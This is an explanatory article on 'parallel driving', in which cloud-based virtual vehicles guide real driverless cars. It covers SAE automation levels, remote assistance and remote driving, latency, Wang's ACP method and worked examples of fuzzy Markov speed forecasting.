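# Parallel driving: supervising and guiding real autonomous vehicles from an artificial world

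## How a driverless car works and how it can be supervised from outside

Parallel driving is a framework for running driverless cars in which every real vehicle has virtual counterparts. These counterparts run in an "artificial world", a cloud-based software model of vehicles, drivers, roads and traffic, and send guidance to the real car. Fei-Yue Wang, a control engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed the framework with colleagues, mainly in China. In two simpler alternatives, a person either advises the car or drives it remotely.

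SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016 and which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example of the kind of situation outside supervision is meant for. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over, and stops. A person somewhere else looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and sends an instruction to proceed. The car then drives over the bag. This case is easy, but it would be harder if the bag were full, or if a child ran after it while the instruction was still on its way.

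### From sensors to steering

The car's automated driving system stopped it. This is the on-board hardware and software that perceives the road, plans a course and controls the vehicle without a human driver. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline. In the perception stage, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and GPS deliver raw data, and deep-learning models find the objects in those data and predict how they will move. Planning then picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. The loop then repeats with fresh data. Humnabadkar and colleagues say it must finish within 100 to 200 milliseconds for safe driving, and they criticise one recent driving model for taking half a second or more.

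The perception software located the bag in the lane but did not recognize that it was empty. Without this information, the planning software had no good reason to rank "drive over it" above "stop". The helper only had to supply that one fact, and the rest of the pipeline could continue as before. But if sudden fog leaves the sensors unable to detect hazards, no single fact will fix the problem, and either somebody else drives or the car stays where it is.

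SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time. The levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5, sort driving features by how much of this task they take over, and only the middle levels matter much for remote help.

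At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over, typically with several seconds' notice. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. The system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, but only in the conditions it was designed for, such as certain streets or weather. Robotaxis operate at Level 4. The level depends on which feature is engaged, so a vehicle can change level during a trip.

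### Four kinds of outside involvement

Two questions separate the ways of helping a car from outside: what reaches it, and who steers.

| Kind of involvement | What reaches the car | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nothing; data only flow out of the car | The automated driving system |
| Remote assistance | Information or advice from a person | The automated driving system |
| Remote driving | Steering, braking or acceleration commands from a person | The person |
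| Guidance by a virtual vehicle | Recommendations that software computes in the artificial world | The automated driving system, so long as it is free to refuse them |

The 2021 text of J3016 is still current, although the standards bodies have marked its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. J3016 covers the two middle rows of the table well but the outer two badly.

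SAE International defines remote assistance as a human elsewhere giving information or advice to an automated driving system that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The system on board performs the complete driving task throughout, even when the advice is a whole new path around roadworks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives examples of light and substantial assistance in *Fleet response* (2024). In the first, a person confirms which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. In the second, a person proposes a path on a blocked, narrow street, and the car's software evaluates the path before using it.

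Remote driving is the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task by a person who is not at the car's own controls. The remote driver can override the automated driving system's steering and speed, and can be any distance from the car. SAE International's definition includes someone who stands next to a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, because that person is the one watching for obstacles such as a dog. It does not include a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign. SAE also avoids the popular term "teleoperation" on the grounds that the literature uses it inconsistently.

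A single obstacle can require assistance and then driving by a person. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for slow Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, describes a vehicle that stops in front of an obstacle and sends a "request for information". A remote assistant replies with a new path. Advice comes first because it lets the automated driving system stay active. If no feasible path exists, or the vehicle cannot follow one, it sends a "request for driving", and a person drives it past the obstacle at no more than 6 km/h for no more than 60 seconds.

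J3016 lists no remote monitor among the roles a person can have. It uses "monitor" as a general word for sensing and processing data in real time, by people or machines, and from Level 3 upwards it leaves the automated driving system to monitor its own performance. It reserves "supervise" for the driver of a Level 1 or Level 2 car, so a person in a control room supervises a robotaxi only in the everyday sense of the word. For slow vehicles, ISO defines remote monitoring as a person elsewhere keeping watch on the communication link, the surroundings, the vehicle, its driving system and its passengers. A further draft standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles*, treats the remote monitor and the remote assistant as separate roles. Not every operator has someone in the monitoring role. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle and only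 answer requests.

J3016 has no term for guidance by a virtual vehicle, because it defines remote assistants and remote drivers as human. A virtual vehicle that recommends a lower speed is therefore not a remote assistant, even though it does the same work. The virtual vehicle might count as part of the automated driving system, since SAE International defines that system as the hardware and software that together perform the driving task and does not specify where they must be located. But the car's own system would then extend into a data centre, and it would make little sense to ask whether the car may refuse the guidance. That question is central to parallel driving, so it seems better to treat the virtual vehicle as a separate category.

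The boundary between assistance and driving is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task. In the bag example, the remote assistant works out what the object is, yet SAE International holds that the automated driving system is still performing the complete task. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that "one additional input" can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo car might properly count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it is waiting for help. Waymo could reply that its software checks each piece of advice against sensor data and may reject it, which no Level 2 system does with its driver.

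According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, though they have done so only in training. This is a borderline case. The prompt is advice if the car's own system still watches for pedestrians while it moves, but if the person has to watch for them, it is hard to see how the prompt differs from the key fob.

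### Simulation, digital twin and parallel system

The artificial world is one of several kinds of virtual road, and people often mix up their names. The clearest way to tell them apart is by their live connection to a real car.

CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, lets researchers train and test driving software on simulated streets. A bag blows across one of those streets only if someone has put it in the simulation, and nothing that happens to a real car at the time changes the scene.

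A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical thing, kept up to date with data from that thing. The display that Waymo's assistants use is a fair example, though Waymo does not call it a twin in *Fleet response*. It shows a three-dimensional scene of what the car perceives around it, refreshed in real time. The car's data flow into the model, but anything sent back to the car comes from the person looking at the screen.

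A parallel system adds feedback from the model itself. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial system that mirrors a physical one, learns from the data of both by running experiments in software, and feeds the results back to the physical system while it operates. Wang calls this combination of modelling, experimenting and running the two systems side by side the ACP method. In parallel driving, if the car met the bag in the road, the artificial world would take in the car's data and simulate several versions of the next few seconds, such as driving over the object, steering round it or waiting. It would then send back a recommendation without a person having to look.

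However, if the car's sensors could not distinguish an empty bag from a full one, a virtual copy that depends on the same sensors cannot either. It needs something extra, perhaps a roadside camera, records from other vehicles, or a better recognition model than the one on board. A human assistant already has the extra knowledge needed.

Researchers don't always follow this three-way distinction, so what a system sends back to the car is a safer guide to its type than what its builders call it. Humnabadkar and colleagues apply "digital twin" to virtual replicas of driving environments for training and testing, which may be plain simulations by the test above. Hu and colleagues write that twins only describe, while parallel systems also predict and prescribe, but a page earlier their twins exchange data with real vehicles in both directions and help to plan their motion. They also rank parallel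 systems as the more advanced technology. That ranking comes from inside the field, since Long Chen, the survey's corresponding author, works at the same institute as Wang.

### Latency and the minimal risk condition

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the person or system supervising it. One-way latency covers a single leg, while round-trip latency includes both sending the picture and receiving the answer. Waymo gives its median one-way latency as about 150 milliseconds for assistance centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers roughly 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250, so a remote helper always sees the street slightly late. ISO defines the resulting "distance error due to latency" as the largest difference between how far away the fastest other road user really is and how far away it appears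 on the remote screen.

If the return leg takes as long as the outward one, the round trip takes 300 or 500 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to think. That delay hardly matters when the car is stopped in front of a bag, but for a person steering a car in moving traffic, it already exceeds the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Humnabadkar and colleagues allow.

If help does not arrive, the car must be able to reach safety alone. The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach it without a human. Depending on what has failed, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane, where it is stable but still blocks traffic. SAE International uses the term for what follows a system failure or a departure from the conditions the system was designed for. The car that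 halted for the bag was not in a minimal risk condition, because neither had happened and it was operating normally while it waited for an answer.

The effect of losing a connection depends on what the connection carries. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes for a maker of driverless trucks that a truck should remain safe even if no assistant ever responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. In remote driving, the connection carries the steering commands, so ISO requires the vehicle to check the connection continuously and stop if it is inadequate. When a virtual vehicle guides the car, the effect could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how heavily the car relies on that guidance.

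People who build and regulate these systems disagree about which arrangement is best. Wang and colleagues hold that the artificial world should guide the car, with a human operator in reserve. Waymo and Aurora hold that the car should keep control at all times while people advise it. A third view is that a remote person should be able to drive the car. The ISO standard for slow vehicles already permits this for one minute at about brisk walking pace.

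## The case for guiding cars from an artificial world

Wang introduced the ACP method in 2004, in an article on complex social and economic systems, and it was applied to cars only later. The initials stand for artificial societies, computational experiments and parallel execution. His group later often wrote "artificial systems" instead of "artificial societies", with much the same meaning.

Writing from Wang's institute, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2015) start *Cyber-physical-social System in Intelligent Transportation* from the premise that people have a fundamentally limited ability to model and predict complex systems, and that managers often want forecasts of things nobody can forecast. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but no equation predicts how 50,000 spectators will behave as they leave a football match in heavy rain. Planners using Wang's method therefore simulate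 many ways the evening could go, rather than seeking a single correct forecast. They look for a plan that copes with most of these possibilities, and correct both the plan and the model as the real evening unfolds.

### The ACP method on a match night

Modellers first build an artificial society out of software agents, each of which represents one person. In Xiong and colleagues' version, an agent has an age, a home, a job, sometimes a car, and a temperament (fast, medium or slow) that affects its top speed and how hard it accelerates and brakes. The model stores each activity in the agent's day as six items: type, place, start time, end time, duration and means of travel. An agent's home and workplace stay fixed, while the chance that it picks a particular shop or stadium depends on the place's distance and size. Agents also marry, have children and die. An unmarried man over 25 and an unmarried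 woman over 23 form a new household with a set probability.

The model differs greatly from a driving simulator because its traffic arises from people's reasons for travelling. If the organisers move the match by an hour, the model produces the new traffic without anyone having to specify it by hand.

The planners then run the evening hundreds of times in computational experiments. In different runs they close a road, add buses, or hold cars in the car park for ten minutes, and they vary the rain and the breakdowns. They then compare how each plan performs across all the runs.

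In parallel execution, the real and artificial evenings run side by side. Detectors feed real traffic counts into the model, the model tests adjustments, and the traffic managers apply the best one and feed the result back. *Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that if the two systems diverge, this counts as a new problem and the cycle starts again. For example, if the real car park empties more slowly than the artificial one, either the model predicts the drivers' behaviour incorrectly or something has blocked the exit.

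Wang and his colleagues applied the method to transport well before they applied it to driverless cars. *Parallel Control and Management for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Wang, 2010) gives an overview of its use in traffic management. Xiong and colleagues list later uses in bus scheduling, evacuation plans for large events, railways and traffic signals. In most of these cases the model advises a control room that has minutes or longer to decide. The planning software in a car has a fraction of a second, so success in the control room is weak evidence that the method can guide a car.

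### People, machines and Popper's three worlds

A "cyber-physical system" is a machine that works closely with the computers that monitor and control it, such as a car with automatic collision avoidance. Xiong and colleagues object that such systems generally take no quantitative account of people and organisations. They prefer a "cyber-physical-social system", made up of a physical system, the people involved with it, and a cyber system that connects the two. It collects data from both the physical system and the people. On the night of a match, for example, road detectors count the cars that leave, while phones and social media show that the game has gone to extra time and most of the cars are still to come.

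*Parallel Driving in CPSS* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), which set out the framework for parallel driving, draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's division of reality into three interacting worlds: physical things, mental states, and products of human thought such as theories. Wang and his colleagues call the third the artificial world. They place the vehicle in the physical world, the driver's attention and intentions in the mental world, and control software and driving information in the artificial world. This classification is convenient, but it gives no reason to think that software can model a driver's intentions accurately, and the engineering case for parallel driving doesn't depend on it.

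A second, more important borrowing is from Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. The same paper calls the physical machine a "Newton machine" and its software counterpart a "Merton machine". Predicting a planet's orbit does not change it, but a warning about a traffic jam can send so many drivers down a side road that a new jam forms there. Any model that guides traffic also changes the traffic it is modelling, which is a good reason to keep model and reality running together instead of planning once and then acting.

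### The 2017 architecture

Wang had used the phrase "parallel driving" in print by 2014. The 2017 paper gives the idea a three-level architecture, with two layers in the last level.

| Level | What it holds | Example on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| I: physical | The real vehicle and the driver's bodily actions | The car, and the driver's hands on the wheel |
| II: mental | The driver's attention, intentions and grasp of the situation | The driver sees a roadworks sign and wants to change lane |
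| IIIa: artificial | Artificial drivers and artificial vehicles | Software versions of driver and car try an early and a late lane change |
| IIIb: artificial | Services that supply information about people, places and technology | A map service reports the roadworks, and roadside sensors report a queue |

Each real car also has its own control module, which links the levels. The module exchanges information with the artificial world and with other cars' modules, and it operates the physical vehicle. It also monitors the human driver's state, behaviour and intentions, and can share control with the driver. In the motorway example, the module would receive the result from the artificial world that an early lane change works better, coordinate with the module of a lorry in the next lane, and move the car over. If the driver then takes the wheel, the car switches to a lower level of automation.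 The three virtual vehicles (descriptive, predictive and prescriptive) connect this software to the real car.

Wang and colleagues' "fundamental principle" is that the artificial layer and the modules deal with the complexity of automated driving "while keeping the real vehicles themselves as simple as possible". Two years earlier, Xiong and colleagues had described cloud services for travellers with a similar slogan, "local simple, remote complex". However, a slow reply to a moving car can be dangerous, rather than just annoying as it would be from a route planner on a phone.

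The 2017 paper does not specify where each module runs. If it runs in the car, the car needs a capable computer and is no longer very simple. If it runs in the cloud and literally "operates" the vehicle, steering depends on the connection, and the module goes beyond offering guidance that the car may refuse. Much of the disagreement about parallel driving is about where the modules should run.

The paper's measured results come from a more modest component called iHorizon, which predicts a car's speed. It rates the driver from 0 (very calm) to 1 (very aggressive), then forecasts speed over the next 5 to 10 seconds and, more roughly, over the whole trip. The forecast uses a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from state *i* (a particular speed and acceleration) to state *j* is *n*<sub>ij</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>, where *n*<sub>i</sub>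 is the number of moves out of *i* in the data and *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of those that lead to *j*. Wang and his co-authors used the forecasts to decide when a plug-in hybrid should draw on its battery. In simulation, the battery's charge differed from the optimum by 3% on average, and fuel use by less than 0.06 kg. This is a respectable result for fuel management, but it provides little evidence about whether an artificial world can guide a car through traffic.

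### Four reasons to keep the car simple

The group bases its case for the simple car on cost, rehearsal, coordination and the mixture of vehicles on the road. Commercial driverless cars now carry their full driving system on board, which affects the four arguments differently.

Han, Cao and colleagues (2018) make the argument from cost most clearly in *From Software-Defined Vehicles to Self-Driving Vehicles*, a report on a workshop that Wang's laboratory and several universities organised in California in June 2017. They write that high-precision equipment makes a driverless car expensive, while conventional equipment makes it less safe. Their "parallel vehicles" are meant to avoid this dilemma by moving some of the processing to a remote centre and some of the sensing to the roadside. Xiong and colleagues add that having a car transmit its position and speed costs much less than fitting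 every other car with sensors good enough to estimate them.

Neither work estimates the saving. Roadside equipment also costs money, though the road's operator may pay for it instead of the car's buyer. Transmission helps only with things that transmit, so it would not help with a bag in the road or a child running after it.

The bigger obstacle is that a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely on its own, and it needs to see where it is going while it stops. The equipment this requires depends heavily on speed. A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 3 metres to stop from 20 km/h, but about 77 metres from 100 km/h, before any allowance for reaction time. A slow shuttle on a fixed route could perhaps manage with cheap short-range sensors and outside guidance, but a robotaxi on a motorway could not. This argument is therefore much weaker now for ordinary cars.

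Rehearsal has fared much better. Dangerous events are so rare that a developer would wait a long time to encounter them on real roads. Wang and colleagues propose using an artificial system to generate many variations on a small set of real data, then training the driving software on both. In one of their examples, developers sample a large number of parking manoeuvres, and a neural network learns which steering actions lead to which final position. If several sets of actions lead to the same position, it keeps only the best, for instance the quickest. Given a parking space, the network then retrieves the actions directly instead of first planning a path.

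A University of Michigan talk at the 2017 workshop gave the most striking figures for rehearsal. According to Han and colleagues, the Michigan team modelled human drivers on 1.3 million miles of ordinary driving, then altered the statistics so the simulated drivers behaved more dangerously around an automated car. This shortened the tests by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

A test full of reckless drivers would exaggerate the crash rate, so the team corrected for this with importance sampling. Each simulated event gets a weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability on real roads and *q* is its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 lane changes in reality and once in 100 in the test. The test makes it 1,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the model of human drivers used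 to estimate *p*, but testing is much faster.

None of this rehearsal requires a live link to a car, though. The Michigan method tests a car before its release. Wang and colleagues themselves cite Waymo, which by its own count had driven over 5 billion miles in its training environments, and Waymo's cars carry the resulting software on board. Rehearsal therefore supports building an artificial world much more strongly than it supports guiding cars from one.

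One version of the case does need the link. *Parallel Radars* (2022), which applies the ACP method to radar and uses driverless mine vehicles as its main example, points out that a vehicle's own computer is too limited to run many predictive experiments. A remote centre could run far more, but its results would help a moving car only if they improved on the on-board plan and arrived in time.

The need for coordination is the argument for outside guidance that better on-board equipment weakens least, because no sensor on a car can see through a building. Xiong and colleagues work through the case of a crowded intersection. Software agents in the approaching cars "call ahead" to request a block of space and time from a traffic manager, which is also software. A block might be the middle of the junction for two seconds from 08:00:14. The manager simulates the journey, then either grants the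 request and sends the car a file of travel guidance, or rejects it and negotiates with the agent. Two reservations conflict only if they overlap in both space and time, so cars could cross in close succession even if their sensors never detected each other. *Parallel Internet of Vehicles* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea from one junction to whole networks of connected vehicles, with an artificial network that runs beside the real one.

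The scheme is weakest at dealing with people who have not made a reservation. Xiong and colleagues include "personal agents" for people with travel needs, and write that their movements at intersections are "simulated and therefore the safeties are guaranteed". But simulation cannot guarantee safety, because a real pedestrian may step into the road when the simulated one waits at the kerb. Coordination could make driverless cars faster and smoother, but each car would still need its own way to detect people in the junction. A simpler system might also deliver part of the benefit, since a roadside camera can warn a car about cross traffic without any virtual vehicles.

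In 2017, Wang and colleagues expected connected vehicles with different levels of automation to share the roads for two to four decades, and argued that this "necessitates a unified approach". The scheme is also meant to handle changes in a car's level of automation during a trip. *Emphasizing the auto in automobile* (2017), the Chinese Association of Automation's press release about the paper, describes one person who takes over from the automation in a traffic jam and another who prefers to drive through a residential area and leave the motorway to the car. In it, Dongpu Cao, one of the paper's authors, complains that the field has no systematic way to combine connectivity with automation, and suggests that a simplified version of the cloud scheme would be relatively easy to achieve in the short term.

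The paper correctly forecast mixed traffic, but its claim that a unified scheme is necessary looks wrong. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers among human drivers whose cars have no control module, using their own sensor data to predict those drivers' movements. Changes of automation level during a trip remain a problem for privately owned cars. A unified scheme might handle them more smoothly, but software that checks whether a driver is ready to take over can run in the car.

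### Big models and the move back into the car

The 2024 paper updates the case to include "big models", the large neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Its first author is Xiao Wang of Anhui University, and its last is Fei-Yue Wang. The paper keeps the earlier division of labour but gives the parts new names. Digital twins of the vehicle, the driver and the traffic describe the world; "metamobility", a kind of metaverse for transport, predicts what may happen; and big models prescribe what to do. The argument from rehearsal is stronger in this version because generative AI can produce traffic situations that have never occurred, as well as copies of rare ones that have.

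The more important change is that Wang and colleagues now describe big models working inside the vehicle, with help from computing in or near it. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, gestures, facial expression and speech. An encoder combines these signals with stored memories, such as traffic rules and past journeys, into a prompt. A standard big model, with no special training for driving, responds to the prompt, and a decoder turns the response into instructions for the car's low-level controls. Because such models can produce plausible but wrong answers, a separate module has to check each proposed action for safety and comfort before the car acts.

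The paper also distinguishes a human driver, a digital driver in software and a mechanical driver in the vehicle. The digital driver learns alongside the human until its algorithms are good enough to install in the mechanical driver, and the human decides when the mechanical driver may take control. A central learner still collects trajectories from many cars and updates each car's memory. But the trained driving software now runs in the car, which is hard to reconcile with a vehicle that stays "as simple as possible". This design is much closer to what commercial developers already do, which is to train driving software in simulation and run it on board.

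Wang and colleagues set six goals, which they call the "6S", for such a system. Safety means fewer accidents, which they would measure per million vehicle miles, along with near misses. Security means resistance to cyberattacks, and sustainability covers emissions and energy use. Sensitivity covers the needs of different road users and wider social effects such as job losses. Service includes short waits and reliable information, and smartness means efficient operation and quick recovery from faults.

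These are reasonable goals for any transport system, so they give no reason to prefer an artificial world to a well-equipped car. They overlap, since less congestion would count towards sustainability, service and smartness. They can also conflict. For example, a car that drives more slowly may be safer but give worse service. The authors propose a chart that scores all six goals in real time but give no rule for trading one against another. They present no experiment and state that the article has no associated data.

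Some newer work in the same tradition deals with traffic control instead of individual cars. *From Concrete to Code*, a survey of AI in transport infrastructure, describes a proposal by Wang and others to use big models to manage infrastructure as a society of interacting agents. It also describes a system by Tian and others in which an artificial traffic system runs beside the real one, tests different signal timings on predicted traffic, and sends the best to the real signals before queues form. The survey reports substantially shorter delays than with conventional signals that react to traffic after it arrives. No car can work out these timings alone, and if they are late or wrong, drivers lose some time at a red light.

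## How the virtual vehicles describe, predict and prescribe

A model can set traffic signals by treating cars as a flow, but to guide one car it needs a copy of that car, forecasts of its next few seconds and a way to turn those forecasts into commands. Teng Liu, an engineer at Chongqing University, wrote two papers with Wang and others that assign these jobs to three virtual vehicles, called descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. *Defining Digital Quadruplets in the Cyber-Physical-Social Space for Parallel Driving* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2020) sets out the equations. *Digital Quadruplets for Cyber-Physical-Social Systems based Parallel Driving* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2020) explains the roles more clearly and reports on trials in the Chinese city of Changshu. Liu and colleagues call the three virtual vehicles the real car's "guardian angels", and all four vehicles together a digital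 quadruplet.

### One cycle of data

Suppose a driverless car is travelling past a school at 30 km/h, with a parked delivery van ahead. The car sends its speed, position, commands and sensor data to the artificial world, where the descriptive vehicle uses them to reproduce the car's motion and surroundings. Any number of predictive vehicles then start from that copy and simulate different versions of the next few seconds, such as a child running out from behind the van or the van pulling out. Each run produces a predicted penalty score. The prescriptive vehicle compares the scores, chooses an action and checks whether the real car can use it.

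The chosen action goes to the real car as guidance and to the descriptive vehicle as an update. The prescriptive vehicle also passes what it has learned to the predictive vehicles so that their next forecasts are more reasonable. The real car's response supplies the data for the next cycle. Liu and colleagues let the virtual copy run asynchronously, without keeping pace with the real car, so it could try a hundred ways of braking while the real car covers a few metres.

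The two papers distinguish prediction from prescription differently. In the one with the equations, the predictive vehicle handles perception, decision-making, planning and control, while the prescriptive vehicle mainly handles communication with the car. In the paper on the trials, the predictive vehicle forecasts the results of the current control actions, and the prescriptive vehicle recommends what to do. The second version is easier to follow and fits the equations well enough.

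### The descriptive vehicle

The descriptive vehicle consists of two functions:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *F*(*a*<sub>i</sub>)  and  *a*<sub>j</sub> = *P*(*s*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *a* is an action, such as pressing the brake, and *s* is a state, such as a speed and position. Liu and colleagues choose the state function *F* so that it returns the state most likely to follow an action, and the policy *P* so that it returns the action with the highest long-term reward in a given state.

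Both definitions need some repair before an engineer could use them. As written, *F* depends only on the action, but the result also depends on the car's current state, so a working version would need that state as a second input. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second slows to about 19 km/h if it started at 30, and to about 39 km/h if it started at 50. *P* chooses the best action, but a faithful copy should do what the real driver does, which is often not the best action. If someone habitually speeds past the school, the copy should speed too. One remedy is apprenticeship learning, which infers a driver's reward from the driver's behaviour. Liu and colleagues mention this technique, but only for the prescriptive vehicle.

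*F* and *P* also have to agree with each other. The self-consistency condition asks for the pair of functions that makes these two gaps as small as possible:

|*s*′ − *F*(*P*(*s*′))|  and  |*a*′ − *P*(*F*(*a*′))|

The first expression starts from a state, uses *P* to find an action, uses *F* to find the resulting state, and measures how far that state is from the starting point. The second makes the same round trip from an action. This resembles dual learning, a machine translation method that *Parallel Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes as one of its models. If software translates an English sentence into Chinese and back, the difference between the two English sentences shows how good the translation is, even without a correct Chinese version for comparison.

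The analogy doesn't fit cars neatly. Unlike a sentence, which should come back unchanged, a car that brakes at 30 km/h should not return to that speed. Read literally, the condition holds only for a car in a steady state. It makes more sense if *P* works backwards and returns the action that *produces* a given state, although *P* is then no longer a policy in the ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues' parking network works this way, taking a final position as input and returning the steering that leads there.

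A round trip can also be consistent and wrong. Two translators who both swap "left" and "right" will reproduce every sentence perfectly. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add constraints that tie the functions to recorded data:

*g*<sub>f</sub>(|*s* − *F*(*a*)|) ≤ 0  and  *g*<sub>P</sub>(|*a* − *P*(*s*)|) ≤ 0

They do not specify *g*<sub>f</sub> or *g*<sub>P</sub>. A simple choice would be to subtract a tolerance, so that the predicted speed may differ from the recorded speed by at most 1 km/h. Because a state contains both speed and position, somebody would also have to decide how to weigh an error of 1 km/h against an error of half a metre.

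Liu and colleagues propose two main methods for learning the functions from data. "Behaviourist" learning copies visible responses without modelling their causes. For example, a neural network might learn to match camera images to the steering angle and brake pressure that a human driver chose. "Cognitive" learning is meant to infer attention, workload and intention from a longer sequence of behaviour, because no sensor measures them directly. Their example is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It uses the traffic and the driver's behaviour to detect a planned lane change, with 96% accuracy half a second before the manoeuvre. They name a third method, "constructivist" learning, but do not develop it.

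The cognitive half matters mainly for cars that a person may drive. A robotaxi has no driver whose intentions need modelling, although the intentions of people in the cars around it affect it just as much.

### Using the gap as an alarm

The gap between predicted and reported states could help to detect problems as well as to fit the model. If the car near the school brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second, the descriptive vehicle predicts a speed of 19 km/h. If the car reports 26 km/h instead, the road may be icy, the brakes may be worn, the speed sensor may be faulty, or the model may be bad.

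This comparison tests whether the car moved as its commands should have made it move, but not whether the commands were sensible. To test that, the virtual vehicle also has to compare the car's reported state with *F*(*P*(*s*)), the state that its own policy would have produced. Suppose the virtual policy slows to 20 km/h beside the van, while the real car accelerates to 35 km/h. The car has carried out its commands as expected, so the gap between *s* and *F*(*a*) is close to zero. But the 15 km/h difference from the virtual policy suggests that the car's planner may have missed something.

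The alarm may also be false, perhaps because the car has detected that the van is empty and the pavement behind it is clear, while the artificial world still includes a child there. A useful alarm would therefore need a threshold, a minimum duration, and a rule for what happens when it goes off.

The papers imply such an alarm but do not build one. Liu and colleagues describe "self-calibration", in which they give the same controls to the real and descriptive vehicles and adjust the model until both produce similar states. They also say that predictive vehicles can evaluate the real car's models, but neither paper sets a threshold at which a gap between the real and virtual vehicles triggers a warning. The only alarm in the Changshu system is for the human remote driver. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, mouth and head, and the system issues a spoken warning after long eye closure, frequent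 yawning or a glance away from the task.

Calibration can even prevent an alarm. If the brakes wear slowly and the model keeps adjusting to the latest data, its predictions will come to match the weakened brakes, and the gap between predicted and actual braking will stay small until the brakes fail. An engineer could avoid this by saving a copy of the model from when the car was known to be sound, leaving that copy unchanged, and comparing the car with both versions.

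### The predictive vehicle and its fuzzy forecast

The main method worked out for the predictive vehicle extends the Markov chain in iHorizon, the speed predictor from the 2017 paper. The simplest such chain sorts speeds into bins, so if one bin ends at 30 km/h, cars at 29.9 and 30.1 km/h can get quite different forecasts.

Fuzzy encoding smooths the jump by letting a speed belong partly to several sets. For example, three triangular sets might peak at 20, 40 and 60 km/h and fall to zero 20 km/h on either side. A speed of 30 km/h then belongs to the 20 and 40 sets to degree 0.5 each and to the 60 set to degree 0, which gives the list (0.5, 0.5, 0).

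Liu and colleagues then divide each degree of membership by the total so that the memberships add up to 1. In this case they already do, so nothing changes, but (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) would become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Suppose past data give these probabilities of moving from one set to another in a single time step:

| From | To 20 km/h | To 40 km/h | To 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
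| 40 km/h | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 km/h | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

To find the next weight for a set, the predictive vehicle multiplies each current weight by the probability of moving from there into the set, and adds up the results:

- 20 km/h: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45
- 40 km/h: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45
- 60 km/h: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The last step turns the weights back into a speed. It averages the sets' centres, multiplying each centre by its set's weight and "volume", here the area of the set's triangle. The three volumes are equal and cancel out, so the forecast is 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.10 × 60 = 33 km/h.

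Anyone programming the method should use the order of the indices in the paper's equation 9, as this example does, because equations 11 and 13 appear to swap the rows and columns of the table. With the numbers above, the swap would produce weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15, which add up to more than 1, and a forecast of 33.3 km/h. The error in the forecast is small enough to escape notice. Equation 12 has a more obvious error, because it defines the centre of a set without dividing by the set's volume. Each triangle here has a volume of 20, so the printed formula would give a forecast of 660 km/h.

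Applying the same table repeatedly gives forecasts further ahead. Two steps ahead, the forecast is about 35 km/h. The car's starting speed matters less with each step, so after many steps the forecast settles at 40 km/h whatever that speed was, and describes only average traffic. Liu and colleagues forecast a car's power demand one step ahead to manage its energy and speed, and use ten-second forecasts for decisions and fleet management.

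The single number also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. If a driver approaching an amber light is equally likely to slow to 20 km/h or speed up to 60 km/h, the method forecasts 40 km/h, a speed the driver will not choose. The weights do show this uncertainty, so a planner should use them as well as the average.

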